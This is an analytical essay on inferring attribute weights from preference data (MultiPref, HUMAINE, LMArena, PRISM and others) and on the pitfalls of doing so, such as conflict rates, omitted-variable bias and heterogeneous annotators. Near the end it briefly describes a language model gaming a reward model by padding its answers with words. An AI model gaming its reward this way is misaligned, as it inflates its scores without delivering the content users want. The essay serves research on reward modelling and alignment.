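In two datasets, the same person judged each attribute and picked an overall winner, so we can count how often people faced a trade-off. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses, mostly to requests from real users. Four people compared the responses in each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. They also said whether the response they preferred was slightly or significantly better, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes.

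Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK for HUMAINE, which they describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then chose the better model or a tie on four attributes: task performance and reasoning; communication style; interaction fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety. Finally, they chose an overall winner or a tie. They declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely bring up the subject.

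### How often the attributes conflict

A conflict pair tests a trade-off because each response is better on something. Pan and colleagues analysed both datasets, and their counts for 30,425 HUMAINE comparisons give this breakdown:

| Pattern across the four attributes | Comparisons | Share | Overall winner was ahead on fewer attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 23,732 | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 756 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
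| Two against one, with one tie | 2,222 | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| Evenly split, or tied on all four | 3,715 | 12.2% | Not applicable |

The last column leaves out overall ties. The second and third rows are certainly conflicts, so at least 9.8% of comparisons tested a trade-off. If all 3,715 comparisons in the last row were evenly split conflicts, the share would be 22%. People named an overall winner in 1,681 of them. If these were the evenly split conflicts and the rest were ties on every attribute, the share would be about 15%.

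MultiPref has fewer conflicts. Pan and colleagues studied 80 raters who had each judged many pairs, and divided their judgments into an earlier and a later set. The earlier set contains 7,337 judgments, about 92 per rater, and at least 225 of them (3.1%) are conflicts. In 283 of the earlier judgments, the rater named an overall winner although neither response dominated. Raters named a winner in 164 of the 180 conflicts that Pan and colleagues examined, so if that rate is typical, the earlier set contains at most about 310 conflicts (4.2%). Thirteen of the 80 raters had no conflicts in the earlier set.

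These shares are far below 74%, the share of pairs that separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness ranked in opposite orders. Reward models almost never produce exact ties, and each scores its own objective independently of the other's score. The conflict rate also depends on which pairs are counted. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) proposes measuring it before training, but counts only pairs in which neither objective is tied. If one objective is tied in 65 pairs out of 100 and the other never is, seven conflicts amount to 7% of all pairs but 20% of the 35 pairs counted.

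People may also see fewer conflicts when they judge every attribute in one sitting. In a pilot for HUMAINE, 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. Petrova and colleagues tried to fit a statistical model with five underlying factors, but the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings gave no basis for treating the two as separate. *Multi-Crit* (2025) similarly found that nearly all the AI judges it tested became less sensitive to trade-offs when they scored all criteria in a single pass.

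### Whose attribute scores

When one response dominated according to a MultiPref rater's own attribute scores, that rater almost always chose it. Pan and colleagues then replaced the rater's scores with the average of the other three raters' scores and applied the dominance rule again. On the 2,707 judgments where both versions picked a winner and the rater had one too, the disagreement with the rater's overall choice was:

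| Source of the attribute scores | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The rater who made the choice | 16 | 0.59% |
| Average of the other three raters | 780 | 28.8% |

The rate was 29.9% on a slightly smaller set of judgments when weused one other rater's scores instead of averaging three, so averaging isn't the cause.

One explanation is that raters perceive the attributes differently, so a response that seems more truthful to one seems less truthful to another. Halo effects could produce the same figures. If raters first decide which response they like and then score the attributes to match, their own scores will predict their choices almost perfectly, while another rater's scores will mispredict them about as often as the two raters disagree overall. The 0.59% is therefore weak evidence that attribute judgments lead to the overall choice.

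Fitted weights also depend on who gave the attribute scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 99.4% of the time has a value 5.1 higher than its rival's, and one that wins 71.2% of the time has a value 0.9 higher. An analyst who took attribute scores from one group and choices from another would estimate much smaller weights, although the people choosing were just as consistent.

The clearest evidence of real disagreement about trade-offs comes from pairs where raters agreed about the attributes. In a sample of 700 pairs, Pan and colleagues found 73 on which all four raters agreed about the direction of every attribute. The attributes conflicted in 23 of these pairs, and raters chose opposite winners in seven of the 23. In four of those seven, even raters whose scores matched on whether each difference was slight or significant chose opposite winners. This didn't happen in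 any of the other 50 pairs. Different weights would explain the opposite choices, but so would inconsistency on close calls.

AI judges often missed these 23 conflicts. Pan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and told the judges to name a winner only if one response dominated. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Whenever a judge named a winner, that response did dominate according to the judge's own attribute scores. Labelling attributes with a model can therefore remove conflicts that four people had agreed on.

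### Cutting down the set of weights

Write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for one rater's weights on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and require them to be non-negative and sum to one. The possible weights then form a triangle, with a corner for each person who cares about only one attribute. If the rater picks A when the attribute differences are x, then w·x must be positive. That condition holds on one side of a straight line through the triangle. (Without the requirement that weights sum to one, the line becomes a plane and each side a half-space.)

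MultiPref's scores allow differences of 0, 0.5 and 1 in either direction. Suppose a rater makes four choices, with A's advantages listed in the order helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness:

| Difference (A minus B) | Choice | What the choice implies | Share of the triangle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | B | w₂ > w₁ | 50% |
| (1, 0, −1) | A | w₁ > w₃ | 17% |
| (1, −1, 1) | A | w₁ + w₃ > w₂ | 4.2% |
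| (−1, 0.5, 0.5) | B | w₁ > (w₂ + w₃)/2 | 2.8% |

The remaining possible weights form a small triangle with corners at (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This rater weights truthfulness between 1 and 1.5 times as heavily as helpfulness. The weight on harmlessness is much less certain and could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly the weight on helpfulness. A dominance pair such as (1, 0, 0.5) would not have ruled out any weights.

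The remaining set of possible weights is sometimes enough to predict which response wins a new pair, even when the exact weights are unknown. If A is ahead by 1 on helpfulness and behind by 0.5 on truthfulness, its advantage in value is 0.25, 0.08 and 0.17 at the three corners of that set. A weighted sum reaches its highest and lowest values at corners, so A wins under all the remaining weights. If A is instead behind by 1 on helpfulness, ahead by 1 on truthfulness and behind by 0.5 on harmlessness, its advantage ranges from −0.17 to 0.08, so either response could win.

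This approach is called robust ordinal regression. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) keep every value function that fits a person's comparisons, because they consider the usual practice of picking one arbitrary. One option is necessarily preferred to another if it does at least as well under every function that fits, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one. Before the person makes any comparisons, necessary preference is the same as dominance. Their version is also more general than a set of weights, since the value of an attribute can rise in uneven steps as long as it never falls.

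Sometimes no weights fit all of a person's choices. According to Greco and colleagues, the person may not add up attributes at all, may have made a mistake, or may have unstable preferences or hidden criteria. Their method can find the smallest group of comparisons whose removal makes the rest consistent, but it can't show which explanation is right. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) extends the test to models in which attributes interact, so choices that rule out a plain weighted sum may still fit a more flexible model.

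### Weight sets for 80 raters

Pan and colleagues built such a set for each of the 80 MultiPref raters. They took each rater's earliest conflict pairs, up to a cap, and used the overall choices to cut down the weights. They then checked which later conflicts the remaining weights settled, and whether the rater had chosen as predicted:

| Cap per rater | Conflict pairs used | Raters with no weights left | Later pairs settled | Wrong predictions |
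|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0 | 62 | 5 of 61 (8%) |
| 2 | 117 | 1 | 92 | 12 of 89 (13%) |
| 4 | 180 | 2 | 110 | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| 8 | 225 | 4 | 98 | 16 of 95 (17%) |

The last column leaves out later pairs that the rater called a tie. With a cap of four, which Pan and colleagues treat as their main result, 78 of 80 raters had a non-empty set. This is weak evidence that people use weights. Fourteen of the 78 sets were non-empty only because the rater's choices imposed no limits on the weights, and most other raters supplied only a few conflicts. In the worked example, nine of the 16 possible patterns of four choices leave some weights in the triangle, so a rater who tossed a coin on every pair would have a non-empty set 56% of the time.

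The predictions, a harder test, were right about 85% of the time with a cap of four, so a rater's earlier choices help predict later ones. But the 15.1% error is more than 20 times the 0.7% for dominance pairs, and with only 106 predictions the true error rate could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. Good predictions also don't require individual weights, because if nearly everyone put helpfulness first, one rater's history would predict another rater's choices too.

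The method treats every choice as free of error, which may explain some of the wrong predictions. A rater who makes a mistake on one conflict in ten has only a 66% chance of getting four right. A mistake doesn't always leave the set empty. If the rater in the example had wrongly chosen A on the fourth pair, the remaining set would have covered 1.4% of the triangle and excluded the true weights. With more choices per rater, the set shrinks further and mistakes do more damage. Pan and colleagues went back to the dominance rule whenever a set was empty, which helps explain why a cap of eight settled fewer later pairs than a cap of four.

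Dominance settled 69.5% of later judgments. Even with a cap of four, the weight sets settled only another 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy on all settled pairs would be 98.8%, but dominance settled most of those pairs.

HUMAINE gives some evidence about weights even without estimating a separate set for each person. When one attribute points against the other three, it can decide the winner only if it outweighs them combined. People sided with the lone attribute in 28 of 723 such cases. The rate was 6.2% when that attribute was trust, ethics and safety, and 2.8% when it was one of the others. Trust may have had a larger weight, or people may have noticed differences in trust only when they were large. HUMAINE didn't record the size of differences, so its data can't separate these explanations. Each percentage is also based on only 14 choices that sided with the lone attribute.

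### A trade-off ratio without a trade-off

Dominance pairs provide no information about the weights in robust ordinal regression, but a Bradley-Terry model can produce an exact trade-off ratio from them alone. In the earlier example, win rates of 88% for an extra point of truthfulness and 73% for an extra point of helpfulness gave a ratio of 2, although no comparison required annotators to give up one for the other.

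Other curves fit the same two percentages perfectly:

| How the win rate depends on the difference in value | Trade-off ratio | A's predicted win rate at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.7 | 42% |
| Normal curve | 1.9 | 48% |
| Logistic curve | 2.0 | 50% |
| Logistic curve, with one choice in five made at random | 2.8 | 69% |

If the curve can take any increasing shape, the ratio can be any number above 1. More dominance pairs of the same two kinds would make the 88% and the 73% more precise but would not rule out any of the four rows. A few hundred choices at (1, −2), where A is one point more truthful and two points less helpful, would distinguish the first row from the last.

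Dominance pairs with gaps of different sizes can do somewhat better. If one point of truthfulness and two points of helpfulness both win 88% of the time, any increasing curve gives truthfulness twice the weight of helpfulness, provided that the same curve applies to both attributes. That condition is an assumption about noise that dominance pairs alone can't test.

In real data the win rates are also too close to 100%. MultiPref raters went against dominance in their own scores only 23 times in 3,269 later judgments, so a ratio from these pairs would depend on how those 23 exceptions were divided among the attributes. Suppose that in 1,000 dominance pairs of each kind, raters went against truthfulness five times and against helpfulness ten times. The logistic curve then gives a ratio of 1.15 between the weights of truthfulness and helpfulness. But if raters click at random on 1% of pairs,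 those clicks would produce about five exceptions in each group. They could account for every exception to truthfulness, so the choices would put no upper limit on its weight.

Most training datasets don't contain win rates for individual pairs, because one person judges each pair once. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such labels could push the differences in value between responses towards infinity. In practice, a neural network gives similar responses similar scores, which keeps the differences finite. Their size and any ratios computed from them therefore depend partly on how the network generalises.

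### AI judges that side with the majority

Weights can fit every choice a judge makes on conflict pairs and still misdescribe how the judge chose. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, in which software can check each response on five pass-or-fail criteria. They gave six AI judges, with reasoning switched off, only a list showing which response was better on each criterion, without naming the criteria. They told the judges to pick a winner only if one response dominated, to answer "underdetermined" for conflicts, and not to use weights or majority voting.

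All six judges handled every dominance pair and every tie correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the judge. Pan and colleagues then swapped the two responses and kept the verdicts that favoured the same response both times. Five judges produced 577 such verdicts in total, and the sixth produced none. All 577 favoured the response that was better on more criteria.

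Equal weights therefore fit all 577 verdicts perfectly, but so do other rules for some of the judges:

| Judge | Stable verdicts | Rules that fit all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | Majority; only the fourth criterion; only the fifth; the last criterion that differs |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 62 | Majority; only the first criterion; only the fifth; the first that differs; the last that differs |
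| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 102 | Majority; the last criterion that differs |
| Phi-4-14B | 165 | Majority |
| GLM-4-9B | 176 | Majority |

Choosing by the last criterion on which the responses differ is equivalent to using weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, because each weight exceeds the sum of the earlier ones. For EXAONE, a ratio of 16 between the last criterion's weight and the first's fits the verdicts exactly as well as a ratio of 1. Majority was the only tested rule that fit the verdicts of Phi and GLM, but even those verdicts don't show that the judge adds up weights, because counting criteria and summing equal weights always give the same winner on pass-or-fail criteria. HUMAINE has the same limitation, since people could only mark each attribute as better, worse or tied.

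Keeping only stable verdicts also removed the ones that no weights could explain. GLM chose whichever response came first, even after the order was swapped, in 766 conflicts, more than four times its number of stable verdicts. Any weights that predict one of the two choices in such a conflict must get the other wrong.

With reasoning on, three judges broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 conflict judgments on similar lists. The majority pattern in the earlier test was therefore at least partly a failure to follow instructions, and a poor guide to what a judge would value if it were free to choose. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the full responses and let it decide how to handle the trade-off, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicts. It did so in 5% of cases where each response was better on one criterion, 66% of cases with two against one, and 96% of cases with four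 against one. When it picked a winner in a case where one response was ahead on more criteria, it always picked that response. In 33 of the 52 answers that gave a reason for the trade-off, the reason was a majority or a count.

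## Seven preference datasets: weights that change with the answers on offer

In MultiPref and HUMAINE, people judged the responses on each attribute and also chose an overall winner. Most preference datasets record only the winner, so an analyst who wants weights has to find the attributes in the responses. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues did this for length, and Sharma and colleagues did it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But testing only attributes chosen in advance can miss others. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead searched seven datasets for any differences between the two responses in each pair.

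The datasets are LMArena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models; HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness; PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people talk to models about values; PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety; pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes; and the preference data used to train the open model Tulu 3.

### Finding the attributes in the text

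The method has four steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract B's embedding from A's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network rewrites each difference as a combination of 32 features, of which only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
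3. Show a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and ask it for a short description, such as "refuses user's request". Have another language model mark which response fits the description better in 300 other pairs, and discard the description if the marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the choice from one feature, z, and the difference in length, ℓ. Repeat this for every feature.

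The regression in the last step is

log-odds of preferring A = α + βz + γℓ.

Movva and colleagues report β as a change in win rate. For responses of equal length, it is how much more often the model predicts a win for A when A has more of the feature than when B does.

The first three steps don't use the choices. This avoids one problem with learning objectives and weights from the same choices, but many other sets of features are still possible. In Community Alignment, the standard autoencoder with 32 features found 24 distinct ones, while one with 128 found 72. Movva and colleagues did find similar features in HH-RLHF when they changed the embedding model or the random seed. The descriptions also match the features only loosely. On average, the marks based on a description correlated at only 0.33 with the feature's values, so a weight on "refuses user's request" is partly a weight on something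 else.

They tested how much the features explain by comparing them with a reward model trained on the full text. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that response A won than to a random pair that response B won, so guessing gets 0.5. Across five datasets, the average AUC was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for the reward model. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

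Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the weight on truthfulness.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the attribute differs within pairs of responses, and expressed if the attribute predicts which response people chose. The rank condition already requires such differences, and an analyst can list the measurable preferences before paying for any labels.

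PRISM and Community Alignment show how much that list depends on the way the responses were produced. Both gave people the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, with settings that encourage variety. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values.

In PRISM, the responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. On abortion or religion, for example, one model would give information and another would decline. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly constant and the content varied, such as whether a response recommended luxury or budget options, or was optimistic or critical. An analyst could use PRISM to estimate how people weigh refusals, but would struggle to do so with Community Alignment, because none of the features described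 for it concerns refusing to answer. Community Alignment would be the better source for estimating how people weigh talk of sustainability, which is not among the features described for PRISM.

The people and their prompts also differed between the projects, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Movva and colleagues say only that how the responses were generated is the likely cause. That explanation is convincing, because a single model with one set of safety training will seldom refuse a request in one answer and comply in the next.

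### Opposite signs for the same attribute

These are some of the expressed preferences, including figures from the full feature lists in the 2025 preprint of the same paper:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
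| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The LMArena and HH-RLHF rows suggest opposite weights on harmlessness. Movva and colleagues checked the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and found that the refusals were usually appropriate and the winning responses often unsafe. But the examples they give are mostly sexual or grotesque fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. People could consistently dislike help with crimes and tolerate lurid stories, so the two figures may be weights on different kinds of harm.

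To compare the datasets more fairly, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Direct, specific answers did well in all five. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped considerably on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of any feature in PRISM. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them.

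A difference in noise scale can't explain these reversals, because it would not change the sign of any effect. People's tastes may differ between datasets, or the same people may want different things from a forum and a chatbot. The attribute may also be correlated with different features of the responses in each dataset.

Sustainability illustrates the last possibility. Responses that mentioned it did very badly in Community Alignment, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left politically. In the examples, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event and gets advice about thrift shops, or asks how to build a website and gets a warning about its environmental impact. A model told to express diverse values had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, and the annotators seem to have rejected the answers for that reason. A reward model trained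 on these preferences could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

### When length stands in for completeness

The sustainability result is a case of omitted-variable bias, in which a measured attribute gets credit or blame for an unmeasured one that accompanies it. Suppose annotators give each point of completeness a weight of 2 and every 100 extra words a weight of −0.5. They like complete answers and mildly dislike long ones. An analyst has measured only length. If 100 extra words bring d extra points of completeness on average, the regression gives

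estimated weight on length = −0.5 + 2d.

The formula is exact for linear regression and approximately right for the Bradley-Terry model. The value of d depends entirely on how the responses were written:

| How the models use extra words | d | Estimated weight on 100 words | Win rate of a response 100 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for content | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Half content, half padding | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
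| Mostly for padding | 0.1 | −0.3 | 43% |

The annotators are the same people in the first and last rows, but someone comparing those rows would conclude that two groups of annotators disagree about length. More data would not correct either estimate, and measuring completeness would not help if completeness rose in exact proportion to length.

A large reversal of this kind appears in real data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 sources. They had 21 language models compare the responses on 87 attributes, one at a time and in both orders, and kept only judgments that survived the change of order. They then checked how often the response with more of an attribute was the one that the dataset labelled as better. These are the medians across the AI judges:

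| Rule for picking the winner | Matches labels in Nectar | Matches labels in PPE Best-of-K |
|---|---|---|
| The more verbose response | 79% | 27% |
| The more concise response | 34% | 78% |

Nectar's labels came from an AI and PPE Best-of-K's from benchmarks, not from people. The two datasets therefore differ in their standard of quality as well as their responses, and Cao, Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to both differences. Their sample from a third source, RM-Bench, better isolates the effect of the responses. They selected preferred responses written in a plain style and rejected ones written in a long, heavily formatted style. Any regression on this sample will show a strong dislike of length solely because of how the pairs were selected.

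### Carrying weights to another dataset

Some attributes favor the same side in every source. In *JudgeProfile*, the response with the more correct final answer matched the label more than half the time in all 17 sources. Other attributes change direction between sources, and pooling the sources hides this. Across the whole collection, the more verbose response matched 58.7% of labels, but this apparent mild preference for verbosity describes neither Nectar nor PPE Best-of-K.

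Cao, Liu and colleagues also fitted weights on all 87 attributes to each AI judge's own overall choices. With the whole collection, weights from two random halves of the data agreed closely, scoring at least 0.91 for each of 19 judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. Within single sources, the average score was between 0.19 and 0.78. A few thousand pairs were too few to estimate the weights of 87 overlapping attributes precisely. Part of any difference between two datasets' weights will therefore be sampling error, but that would not explain a change from 79% to 27%.

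They then replaced the judges' priorities with weights fitted to each source's labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. This is good evidence that weights fitted to a dataset predict other choices in that dataset. It doesn't test whether one source's weights would work in another, because each source got its own weights.

Even within a source, different sets of weights could predict the labels accurately. For the judge Qwen3.5-9B, a fit using only six attributes predicted 70.9% of the labels, against 71.6% with all 87, though the two sets of weights had a similarity of only 59% (100% would mean they pointed in the same direction). When Cao, Liu and colleagues put six criteria in the prompt of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, its accuracy rose by three percentage points, but its implied weights moved slightly further from those fitted to the labels.

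### Adding controls

The obvious remedy for omitted-variable bias is to measure the missing attribute and control for it. Movva and colleagues did this for length. Without that control, features that amount to length appeared among the expressed preferences. They also checked whether LMArena users' preference for sexual content was only a dislike of refusals. The preference persisted when they controlled for refusals and when they removed every pair in which a response explicitly refused.

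Each of the main estimates includes only one feature besides length. When the ten strongest features were entered together in each of five datasets, 47 of the 50 estimates remained statistically significant. Most of the features therefore aren't duplicates of each other, but part of each one's effect could still come from something outside the list, such as accuracy.

LMArena bases its public ranking on a Bradley-Terry model with one score for each language model. An adjustment called style control adds differences in length and formatting to the regression, so that each score reflects what remains after allowing for them. This makes it harder to climb the ranking by padding answers, but the coefficient on length is not the weight that voters put on length.

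Suppose the annotators from the length example compare two models, M and N. M's answers are on average 200 words longer and one point more complete, so their value is higher by 2 − 1 = 1, and M wins about 73% of the time. If models mostly use extra words for content, the regression estimates the weight on length at 0.5 per 100 words. Length then accounts for all of M's lead, and the models tie after the adjustment for length.

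Whether a tie is the right result depends on what "the same length" means. If an editor could cut 200 words of padding from M's answers and keep the content, M's lead would grow to 2 and it would win 88% of the time. If the cuts also removed the extra content, the two models would tie. We can't tell from the votes which would happen, because nobody voted on the shortened answers.

### What a causal reading assumes

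A claim about shortened answers is a claim about cause and effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment given to a person, and the choice as the outcome. They then adapt the standard assumptions of causal inference. One of these, positivity, requires every combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of appearing. No dataset of text could cover all combinations, so they replace it with assumptions about a shorter list of features:

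| Assumption | Meaning | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one this person would make if given this pair | The choice depends on which pairs came before |
| Unconfoundedness | Who judges a pair is unrelated to what that person would prefer | People judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves |
| Latent sufficiency | The features capture everything in the text that affects its value | Length is on the list and completeness isn't |
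| Latent positivity | Every combination of the features can occur | Professional topics always come with a formal tone |

If all four hold, the win rate for any combination of features is also the win rate we would get by deliberately producing that combination. Latent positivity is stricter than the rank condition because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't assume that value is a weighted sum, so the analyst has to see every combination.

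Kobalczyk and van der Schaar put most emphasis on the failure that can occur when annotators write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Suppose experts give jargon a weight of 1 and everyone else gives it −1. Experts are 20% of the population but write 80% of the prompts for which the two answers differ in jargon. The answer with more jargon then wins about 64% of these comparisons. If the researchers instead assigned the same prompts to people at random, it would win about 36%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes a group of judges that is 80% experts and the second describes one that is 20% experts.

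LMArena has this problem because its users judge answers to their own prompts. People who request explicit stories are likely to want them more than the average user does. The 31-point loss for refusals therefore reflects the preferences of people who make such requests, and is a poor guide to how the public would weigh harmlessness.

Comparing Movva and colleagues' features with a reward model partially tests latent sufficiency. If the features captured everything relevant and their effects were additive, reading the full text would not improve predictions. In HH-RLHF, the reward model, which reads the full text, reached an AUC of 0.789, against 0.587 for the features, so at least one of those conditions fails there. In LMArena the AUCs were close, at 0.716 and 0.700, but that doesn't show that the list of features is complete. If length and completeness always rose together, for example,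 length alone would predict as well as both.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also let the prompt change how much a feature matters. Making an answer more concise can improve a summary but spoil a short story, because their ideal lengths differ. A single weight on conciseness would depend on how many summaries and stories the dataset contains. Adding more attributes of the responses wouldn't make that weight transferable, because the trade-off varies with the task.

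### Changing one attribute at a time

An experimenter can break the link between length and completeness by editing a response. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited responses to vary length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They followed RATE, a method by Reber and colleagues in which a language model rewrites every response twice, first to add the attribute and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any other changes the model tends to make should affect both.

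For each attribute, three people judged 100 such pairs, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference. Averaged across the attributes, having more of an attribute had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on about 15% for list formatting.

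Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one used lists or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The preference for structure largely held up in the edited pairs. Jargon's slight advantage may have come from other qualities of the answers that contained it. Edited pairs can expose this kind of confounding, which a larger sample of ordinary pairs would not reveal.

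The edits can change more than the attribute they target. In one example of added length, the original sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and mentions cortisol levels, so the annotators' verdict reflects added content and jargon as well as length. Each percentage also has a margin of error of about ten points, because there are 100 pairs per attribute.

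A reward model's scores contain no random noise, so we can infer the sign of a weight from how often the model picks the edited response, but little about its size. The change in the model's score is more useful because we can compare it with the change caused by a different edit. People have no such score, so trade-off ratios estimated from their choices would still depend on the shape of the noise curve, as with dominance pairs.

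### Coefficients that only need to predict

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's choices, but argue that a model can learn a feature even if it isn't causal. A developer who wants to know how training will change a model may not care why annotators disliked an answer.

They have decent evidence for this. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, reversed the labels and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%; guessing would score 25%. Its other scores barely changed. The feature correctly identified examples that trained the model to favour unsafe answers, whatever the voters' reasons were.

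But a coefficient can also mispredict what a reward model learns. In the example where extra words mostly add content, a regression on length alone gives length a coefficient of 0.5. A reward model takes the whole text as input, so it could detect completeness directly and learn that length itself counts slightly against an answer. It could equally learn to reward length and ignore completeness, since both rules do well on the training pairs. Which rule it learns depends on the network and on how easy each attribute is to detect.

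The difference matters once a language model trains against the reward model. Adding words is easier than adding content, so if the reward model has learned to reward length, the language model can raise its score with padding. In the new responses, length no longer indicates completeness, and the coefficient that predicted annotators' choices in the old data now has the wrong sign. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding edited pairs to the training data, with labels that always favoured the response without the exaggerated attribute. Reward models then disagreed with people on 32.5% of the edited pairs, down from 39.4%. But the researchers based those labels on their own view of what should count, so the new weights partly reflect their preferences as well as the annotators'.

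The reply is even less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether annotators followed their instructions. If the instructions said to ignore length, a length coefficient of 0.5 could mean that annotators disobeyed, or that they cared only about completeness and each extra 100 words added a quarter of a point of completeness.

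## PRISM: weights that differ from person to person

Even when an analyst has measured every attribute that matters, weights fitted to all annotators' choices together may not match any one annotator's weights. Suppose half of the annotators give truthfulness a weight of 4 and helpfulness a weight of 1, while the other half give them weights of 1 and 2. If response A is one unit more truthful than response B and one unit less helpful, the log-odds of choosing A are 3 in the first group and −1 in the second. The first group picks A 95% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so A wins 61% of all comparisons. The log-odds for the combined choices are therefore 0.45, while the average of the two groups' log-odds is 1.

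The two figures differ because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Moving from a log-odds of 1 to 3 raises the win rate by 22 percentage points, while moving from 1 to −1 lowers it by 46. Strong preferences therefore count for less than their size suggests. *The Sign Estimator* criticizes standard ways of pooling feedback for this.

### What pooled weights measure

The same two groups give these results on three kinds of pair:

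| Difference (A minus B) | Log-odds, first group | Log-odds, second group | Average log-odds | Pooled win rate | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 3 | −1 | 1 | 61% | 0.45 |
| (1, −2) | 2 | −3 | −0.5 | 46% | −0.14 |
| (2, −1) | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 75% | 1.10 |

Any two of the pooled win rates are enough to solve for two pooled weights, but different pairs give different weights. The first and second rows give weights of about (1.05, 0.59), a trade-off ratio of 1.8. The first and third rows give (0.65, 0.20), a ratio of 3.3. The groups' own ratios are 4 and 0.5. No single set of weights fits all three rows, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that one Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

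The average weights, (2.5, 1.5), arguably represent the population better. If each person's value for a response is a weighted sum and everyone counts equally, the response's average value is its value under the average weights, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. But when the weights are estimated from choices, more consistent annotators count for more in the average, because each person's weights include a noise scale.

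Choices recorded without any link to the people who made them don't determine the average. The 61% in the first row could also come from a population in which 83.5% of people have a log-odds of 1 and 16.5% have a log-odds of −6. The average is then −0.16, which favours B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover even the ranking of responses by average value from such data. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority would benefit greatly from the information. A chatbot trained on the pooled choices learns to leave the grants out, although mentioning them has the higher average value.

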